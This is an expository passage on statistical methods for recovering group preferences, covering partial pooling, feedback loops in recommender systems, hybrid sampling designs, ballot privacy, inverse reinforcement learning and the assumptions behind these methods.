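Having the right category for a small group is not always enough to recover its preferences. Totals are often consistent with any preferences the group might have, and a Borda count does not measure how strongly the group's members care. Individual records avoid the first problem, but if only a few come from the group, the estimate may depend more on the majority's data than on the group's.

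Suppose that a large firm wants to know how many of its accountants keep their blinds open. The true rate is 0.25, and the average across all the firm's groups is 0.75. The firm has records for about five accountants. That is very little evidence, so its model combines the accountants' own figure, $y_B$, with the overall average, $m$. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*. The estimate is

$$\hat b=k\,y_B+(1-k)\,m,\qquad k=\frac{V_{\text{groups}}}{V_{\text{groups}}+V_{\text{sample}}}.$$

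$V_{\text{groups}}$ is the variance of the true rates between groups, and $V_{\text{sample}}$ is the sampling variance, meaning how much the accountants' figure would vary by chance from one sample to another. If these are 0.01 and 0.04, then $k=0.01/0.05=0.2$, and the expected estimate is

$$0.2\times0.25+0.8\times0.75=0.65.$$

Three-quarters of the accountants keep their blinds closed, but the firm would conclude that about two-thirds keep them open.

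Firms and researchers pool because it makes estimates more accurate on average, but less accurate for the most unusual groups. If the variances are right, pooling cuts the average squared error for a typical group from 0.04 to 0.008. Under the model, most groups are within about 0.1 of the overall average, but the accountants are 0.5 away, so pooling raises the expected squared error of their estimate from 0.04 to about 0.16.

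More data helps here only if it is about accountants. Data on ten times as many accountants would lower the sampling variance to 0.004 and the expected estimate to 0.39, and data on a hundred times as many would lower the expected estimate to 0.27. Records for another thousand engineers would only make the overall average more precise. A very small group may not have enough members to supply the data needed.

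Without pooling, the firm could easily make the opposite error. Suppose a group has the same true rate as everyone else, 75 percent. In about one in ten samples of five, two or fewer will have open blinds, and the firm would then report a rate of 40 percent or less. If it had 20 such groups, it should expect about two to look very unusual by chance. Ecological methods can also exaggerate differences for reasons other than chance, as they did with the gap in party registration between Black and white voters in North Carolina.

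### Acting on the estimate

Suppose the firm now installs automatic blinds. It estimates that 65 percent of accountants like their blinds open, so it opens the accountants' blinds every morning, along with everyone else's. Half of the people who want their blinds closed get up and close them, and the other half don't bother.

A quarter of the accountants wanted an open blind anyway, and another 37.5 percent now leave theirs open, so by evening 62.5 percent are open. For the same reason the overall average rises from 0.75 to 0.875. If the firm repeats its study with the same method and the same variances, the expected estimate is

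$$0.2\times0.625+0.8\times0.875=0.825.$$

The estimate has risen from 0.65 to 0.825, although nobody's preferences have changed. Before the automatic blinds, enough data on accountants would have brought it down to the true figure of 0.25. Now more data would bring it down only to 0.625, and the firm would be more confident in it. If people gradually give up closing their blinds, the figure will rise further. A robot using RLSP could start a similar cycle, because it tends to infer that people want the state it finds, and its efforts to preserve that state would then look like further evidence that they want it.

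Researchers have found this kind of loop in simulations of recommender systems, which suggest films or products and then learn from what people choose. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), women were the minority. Over repeated rounds, their recorded tastes moved towards those of the whole population, and changed more than men's did. *Understanding and Mitigating Multi-Sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), which describes the experiment in more detail, suggests that this happened because men had supplied most of the ratings, so the population's average was close to men's tastes from the beginning. The simulation changed only the system's record of the women's tastes, not the tastes themselves, but later recommendations depend on that record.

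*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) found that such loops make people's behaviour more alike, and that the people who benefited least from the system were those whose behaviour had converged most. How strong these effects are outside simulations depends on how often people ignore recommendations.

Dissatisfied users may also stop using a system, which removes them from the next version's training data. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models this process. A system that minimises its average error can serve a small group badly, since the group hardly affects the average. More of the group's members then leave, so the group has even less effect on how the next version is trained.

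For example, suppose a minority makes up 10 percent of a chatbot's users, and 20 percent of the minority and 5 percent of the majority leave each month. If nobody joins, the minority's share falls to 1.4 percent within a year. The overall proportion of users who leave each month falls from 6.5 to 5.2 percent, so the company might well think its service has improved.

The paper proposes minimising the error for whichever group is worst off, which doesn't require knowing who belongs to which group. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) shows that some common fairness rules don't stop the decline, and can speed it up, because they equalise something other than what makes people leave. If people leave because of the errors they experience, equalising average error between the groups keeps their shares stable.

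The loop can eventually change the preferences themselves. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if developers judge an AI system only by how well it satisfies the preferences people express, they can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want. After a few years of automatic blinds, many of the accountants might sincerely prefer them open. A survey would then match the firm's estimate, but the firm couldn't tell from it whether the blinds had followed the accountants' preferences or produced them.

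## Extra data that make individual preferences recoverable

The firm could have found out by picking a few accountants at random and keeping their blinds manual. About a quarter of those blinds would have been open by evening, compared with 62.5 percent of the automatic ones. If the two groups of accountants gave different answers in a survey years later, the firm would know that the system had also changed what people want.

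Records from a few manual blinds would be more useful here than thousands more from automatic ones, because they show how people set blinds without the system.

### Adding a few individual records to the totals

In the office with two floors, three explanations fitted the totals exactly. Of the 40 accountants upstairs, 10 had open blinds under the first explanation (Goodman's), 22 under the second and 29 under the third. Suppose an observer checks five of those accountants' desks, chosen at random, and finds four open blinds. The chance of this is about 1 percent under the first explanation, 20 percent under the second and 40 percent under the third. These five records make Goodman's explanation very unlikely, but separating the other two would take more.

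Once the observer knows the accountants' rate, the floor's total gives the engineers' rate too. Statisticians call this combination of totals and a sample of individual records a *hybrid design*. *Alleviating Linear Ecological Bias and Optimal Design with Subsample Data* (Glynn, Wakefield and colleagues, 2005) shows that where a linear model is appropriate, the individual records can remove the bias of ecological inference, and the totals then make the estimates more precise. When Glynn and colleagues estimated the effect of a college degree on wages, they used the totals to decide whom to sample and got good precision from a fraction of the observations.

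In *Hierarchical Models for Combining Ecological and Case-control Data*, Haneuse and Wakefield (2006) tested a hybrid design on infant deaths in North Carolina, where they could check the estimates against complete records. They combined county totals with 20 records from each of the 100 counties. Half of the 20 were deaths if the county had enough. The table gives odds ratios with 95 percent intervals, and a ratio of 2 means that the odds of death are twice as high.

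| Comparison | All records | Sample alone | Sample and totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority and white babies, mother not a teenager | 2.49 | 2.13 (1.69–2.68) | 2.31 (1.99–2.66) |
| Teenage and older mothers, white baby | 1.56 | 1.34 (0.96–1.89) | 1.54 (1.22–1.94) |

Adding the totals moved both estimates closer to the truth and narrowed the intervals. With the sample alone, a researcher could not have ruled out that a mother's age made no difference. A second sample, of 900 records from only nine counties, gave worse estimates. The estimated odds ratio for teenage mothers was 2.53 with that sample alone and 2.06 with the totals added, while the true value was 1.56. The researchers drew only one sample of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

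*Strategies for monitoring and evaluation of resource-limited national antiretroviral therapy programs* describes a similar check on the records of 82,877 HIV patients. The youngest and oldest patients had the worst outcomes, but an analysis of clinic totals suggested a straight-line effect of age instead. A sample of 5,000 patients, 6 percent of the records, gave results consistent with the full data.

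Individual records also let researchers test assumptions they can't test with totals alone, such as whether people behave differently depending on who lives around them. But the sample has to come from the same population as the totals, and the people in it must resemble those left out. If only accountants who like daylight let the observer look at their desks, the estimate that combines their records with the totals will be wrong.

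### Whom to sample when a group is small

On the lower floor, with 90 engineers and 10 accountants, the accounting identity shows whose records are worth most. If $x$ is the accountants' share of the floor, an error of $e$ in one group's rate causes this error in the other's:

$$\text{error for accountants}=-\frac{1-x}{x}\,e,\qquad \text{error for engineers}=-\frac{x}{1-x}\,e.$$

With $x=0.1$, a 5-point error in the engineers' rate produces a 45-point error in the accountants' rate, while a 5-point error in the accountants' rate produces an error of about half a point in the engineers' rate. Checking all ten accountants gives both rates exactly. If the observer checked ten engineers instead, any number of open blinds among the accountants would still be possible.

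Rare outcomes work the same way. No county in the infant mortality data had more than 17.5 deaths per 1,000 births, so a random sample of 2,000 births would have contained 35 deaths at most. Haneuse and Wakefield deliberately sampled 885 deaths. If a researcher has a record of every death and the totals give the number of births of each type, the researcher can calculate the number of survivors of each type by subtraction, so records of surviving babies add nothing.

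Ordinary surveys include too few members of small groups for the same reason. Equitable Growth's *Oversampling in surveys captures key data about U.S. racial and ethnic groups* (2020) gives the example of Black women with college degrees, for whom most surveys produce estimates with large errors or none at all. A random sample of 1,000 people would include about 20 members of a group that makes up 2 percent of the population, and the margin of error for that group could be as large as 22 percentage points. Oversampling the group to reach 400 members would reduce the maximum to about 5 points. The researcher then has to give those members less weight when estimating the average for everyone.

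Oversampling a group is easy only if researchers can identify its members beforehand. Exit pollsters can't, because voters leave quickly, but they can choose which precincts to survey. Greiner and Quinn (2010), in *Exit Polling and Racial Bloc Voting*, compared different choices in simulated elections. They made white voters more Republican where fewer Hispanic people lived, which violates coarsening at random, and then estimated Hispanic support for the Democrat. Surveying mainly in racially mixed precincts gave errors 20 to 30 percent smaller than surveying mainly in uniform ones. A survey adds less in a nearly uniform precinct because the totals already show how the main group voted.

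In the same simulations, the 95 percent intervals from totals alone contained the true figure only about 68 percent of the time. Adding a survey raised this to about 85 percent and cut the typical error by 30 to 60 percent. The combination also did better than the survey alone, except when the researchers made white voters' support vary from about 90 to 30 percent depending on their neighbours. In that case, the misleading totals made the combined estimate 10 to 20 percent less accurate than the survey alone in integrated areas.

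Greiner and Quinn also ran a real exit poll in Boston in November 2008, with more than 400 student pollsters at 39 polling places. One ballot question was whether to remove criminal penalties for possessing small amounts of marijuana. Asian people made up about 9 percent of the city's voting-age population.

| Data | 95 percent interval for Asian support |
|---|---|
| Precinct totals | 3 to 99 percent |
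| Exit poll | 34 to 68 percent |
| Both | 54 to 73 percent |

Only the combined data show that a majority of Asian voters supported the measure. Greiner and Quinn suggest that the poll showed that Asian voters tended to vote like others in their precinct, especially white voters, whose preferences could be partly inferred from the totals. The narrower interval therefore depends on a model of how groups vary together. The result can't confirm that the model is right, because nobody knows the true figure for Asian voters.

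### Ballot records and privacy

When the missing information is which choices came from the same person, anonymous ballot records can supply it. Each record lists everything one voter chose, without a name. With such records, Kuriwaki and McCartan could count ticket splitters directly. But the records don't include race, so they can't show how racial groups voted. North Carolina's voter list includes race but not votes. Joining names to ballots would connect race to votes, but it would also end the secret ballot.

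Removing names from ballot records doesn't always keep votes secret. If a voter mentions that she wrote in her neighbour's name for a minor office, anyone who knows her precinct could look for that ballot and read her other choices. A vote buyer could ask for an unusual combination of choices in minor races as proof. Election offices can reduce the risk by merging small precincts before publishing the records, but this removes local detail that researchers need.

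Linked data can also expose people who never agreed to take part. Suppose a bay has ten accountants, and the published total shows that three of them have open blinds. Nine share their records, and two of those nine have open blinds. The tenth accountant's blinds must then be open, even though she refused to share her record. Inferring missing people by subtraction makes linked samples efficient, but it also threatens those people's privacy, especially in small groups.

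### Observing people in different settings

Even complete records of one person's behaviour fit many rewards, but observing her in a second setting can narrow them down. Alice can work at her desk or in the kitchen, which has a coffee machine, and she chooses the kitchen 88 percent of the time. Let $k$ be how much more she values the kitchen itself than her desk, and $c$ the value of the coffee. Under the Boltzmann model,

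$$k+c=\ln\frac{0.88}{0.12}\approx2.$$

She might love the kitchen or only the coffee. After the coffee machine breaks, she chooses the kitchen 62 percent of the time. That gives $k\approx0.5$, so the coffee must be worth about 1.5.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this succeeds in general. For one person in one setting, every reward that fits her behaviour has the form

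$$r(s,a)=\lambda\ln\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $\pi$ is her observed policy, $\lambda$ measures how noisy her choices are, $T$ gives the chance that each action leads to each next state, and $\gamma$ is how much she values the future. The function $v$, the value of being in each state, can be anything, so the observer has one unknown number for every state.

A second setting has its own $v$, which doubles the number of unknowns to $2|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. But both versions of the formula must give the same reward for every state and action, which provides an equation for each. The equations determine the reward, apart from a constant, exactly when

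$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The rank is the number of non-redundant equations, and there is a pair of blocks for each of the $m$ actions. Two identical settings fail this test because the second only repeats the first one's equations. In one experiment on a grid of 100 squares, moves went to a random neighbouring square 20 percent of the time in one setting and 40 percent in the other, and this difference was enough to recover the reward. A difference in how much people value the future can also be enough.

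The two settings may belong to two people, but those people must then share the same reward, possible states and possible actions. If Ben works in the building with the broken coffee machine, we can combine his choices with Alice's only by assuming that he likes kitchens and coffee as much as she does. The method therefore can't reveal that two people want different things. Rolland and colleagues point out that an observer could instead watch one person as her surroundings change, which requires only that her preferences stay the same.

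Rawat and Rust describe an application to Google Maps in which researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The quality of the recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 percent. The trips covered many roads and conditions, but pooling them works best if travellers make these trade-offs in similar ways.

Observing more people or settings cannot reveal a preference about something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather. If the sun doesn't change what Alice gets from each action, she behaves the same way whether or not sunny days make her happy. Rolland and colleagues prove this, but show that an incomplete reward can still be useful. In a simulated grid with wind, they never recovered the full reward, but after observing behaviour under four wind patterns they could predict the best behaviour under any other.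 Restricting the reward to a few known features can also help. In a model of a firm's investments, assuming that the reward depended only on sales, existing capital and new investment made it fully recoverable.

If observers can choose the settings, they can look for the most informative ones. Rolland and colleagues credit Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh with showing that an observer who picks the settings one after another can recover the reward up to a constant.

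### When people arrive, leave or gain influence

These methods need records of what each person did, which nobody has for a thermostat. An observer can still learn something by watching the setting when the people change. Suppose ten people have equal influence and the setting is the average of their ideal temperatures, 22 degrees. Ann leaves, and the other nine settle on 21.8. The ten ideals added up to 220 and the remaining nine add up to 196.2, so Ann's must have been 23.8. With $n$ people, and settings of $s$ before and $s'$ after,

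$$\theta_{\text{Ann}}=n\,s-(n-1)\,s'.$$

The calculation is very sensitive to error. If each reading could be off by 0.1 degrees, the estimate for Ann could be off by almost 2 degrees. On a floor of 100 people, it could be off by almost 20 degrees.

It also depends on equal influence. If Ann had weight $w$, the observer learns only that

$$s-s'=w\,(\theta_{\text{Ann}}-s').$$

A fall of 0.2 degrees could mean that she had a tenth of the influence and wanted 23.8 degrees, or a fifth of the influence and wanted 22.8. An observer would learn more if all the accountants moved to another floor, because the thermostat would then reflect only what the engineers want.

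Changes in influence are useful when the observer already knows people's preferences. If the engineers want 21 degrees and the accountants want 24, a setting of 22 implies a weight of one third for the accountants. If an accountant then becomes office manager and the setting rises to 22.5, the accountants' weight is now one half. The observer should also check a similar floor where nobody's role changed, in case the whole building became warmer for another reason.

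An employer could go further and assign desks at random, so that accountants would be more common on sunny floors only by chance. Kuriwaki and McCartan compare how people end up in different places to how patients end up with different treatments, and random assignment solves the same problem in both cases. But if people copy their neighbours, the floor totals could still be misleading.

### Choosing what to ask

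The simplest way to fill a gap in what is known about someone's preferences is often to ask them. The robot that walked through the far-away vase could have asked Alice about it in a few seconds, and her answer could have saved the vase. A question about her favourite carpet would have been just as easy but would not have changed the robot's route.

We can put a number on this difference. If $d$ is a decision, $U$ its value and $z$ the answer to a question, then the question is worth

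$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_d\,\mathbb{E}[U(d)\mid z]\Big]-\max_d\,\mathbb{E}[U(d)].$$

The first part is what the decision-maker can expect after hearing the answer, and the second is what she can expect without it. She should ask when the difference is greater than what she loses by asking.

A manager is considering raising the office temperature by one degree. Each of the 90 engineers would lose about 1 unit of comfort. There is a 30 percent chance that the cold makes the ten accountants miserable, in which case each would gain 20 units, and a 70 percent chance that they would gain only 2 each. The manager has decided to maximise total comfort. Raising the temperature would then be worth $200-90=110$ in the first case and $20-90=-70$ in the second. The average is

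$$0.3\times110-0.7\times70=-16,$$

so without asking she leaves the thermostat alone. If she asks the accountants and gets a truthful answer, she raises the temperature only when they are miserable, which is worth $0.3\times110=33$ on average. The question is therefore worth 33 units.

She might also be unsure whether each engineer would lose 0.9 or 1.1 units, with even odds. The engineers' total loss would be either 81 or 99 units, both more than the accountants' expected gain of 74, so she would leave the thermostat alone either way. Asking the engineers is therefore worth nothing, even though she is less certain about their answer than about the accountants'.

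But the accountants have a reason to exaggerate. If they would claim to be miserable with probability $q$ when they are only slightly cold, the value of asking falls to $33-49q$, which reaches zero when $q$ is about two thirds. The manager could ask them to give up something small in exchange for more heating, such as part of their equipment budget, but then their answer would also depend on how much they value the equipment.

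People may also misreport without meaning to, or not answer at all. In Greiner and Quinn's poll, only about 57 percent of the voters approached took part. After the researchers adjusted for missing answers, the poll's estimates of the Yes and No shares were close to the official count, but it overestimated how many voters had skipped a question on the ballot. Totals can reveal such errors in a survey, and surveys can also correct totals. But neither would show that an accountant who says 22 degrees is fine has only given up on anything warmer. To find that out, someone would have to let her try a warmer room and then ask her again.

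### The main assumptions

Researchers can use linked records to check some assumptions that they can't test with totals. They can also see how often an assumption holds in other places, and Jiang and colleagues collected 8,430 datasets with known answers for this purpose. The table lists the main assumptions behind the methods for recovering preferences.

| Assumption | What it requires of a shared environment | Can data test it? | Where it is plausible | Error if it fails |
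|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | People usually choose what they like better, and their mistakes are random | Not from behaviour alone | Simple, familiar choices | Lapses and habits look like preferences |
| Shared reward | Everyone whose behaviour the observer combines wants the same things | Yes, with enough records of each person | Widely shared wishes, such as keeping vases intact | Different tastes disappear into one |
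| Coarsening at random | Among similar units, a group's average behaviour is unrelated to the unit's mix and size | Partly with totals, better with linked records | Randomly assigned desks, if people don't copy each other | Gaps between groups come out too large, too small or reversed |
| Positivity | The mix of groups still varies among similar units | Yes | Many units, some with mostly one group | Unstable or impossible estimates, especially for small groups |
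| Contextual reinforcement | Gaps between groups within units run in the same direction as differences between units within groups | Only with individual records | Local norms that match the views of the local majority | The wrong group appears to have the higher rate |
| Straight-line context effects | Each group's average changes steadily with the unit's mix | Partly, since impossible ranges count against it | Gradual differences between areas | A narrow range that misses the truth |
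| Known social influences | The observer knows whose choices affect whose | Partly, by changing some people's behaviour | Private choices that others can't see | Imitation looks like preference |
| Known influence weights | The observer knows how much each person counts | Not from one joint outcome | Formal votes with published rules | The preferences of the powerful look like everyone's |
| Efficiency, with exclusive goods | The group wastes nothing, and some goods have only one user | Partly, when prices and influence change | Stable couples | Wrong conclusions about who gained from a change |
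| Similar spread of raters' values | Raters differ from the average by similar amounts for every option, independently across options | Not from anonymous choices | Small matters of taste | A mild majority outweighs a desperate minority |
| Representative sample | The people sampled resemble the rest of their group | Partly, against known totals | Random samples with few refusals | Volunteers' preferences stand in for the group's |
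| Stable preferences | People want the same things before and after a change | Partly, by leaving a random group unchanged | Short periods | New tastes look like new influence |
| Sincere answers | People know what they want and say so | Partly, against later behaviour | Questions where exaggerating gains nothing | Exaggeration or resignation looks like preference |
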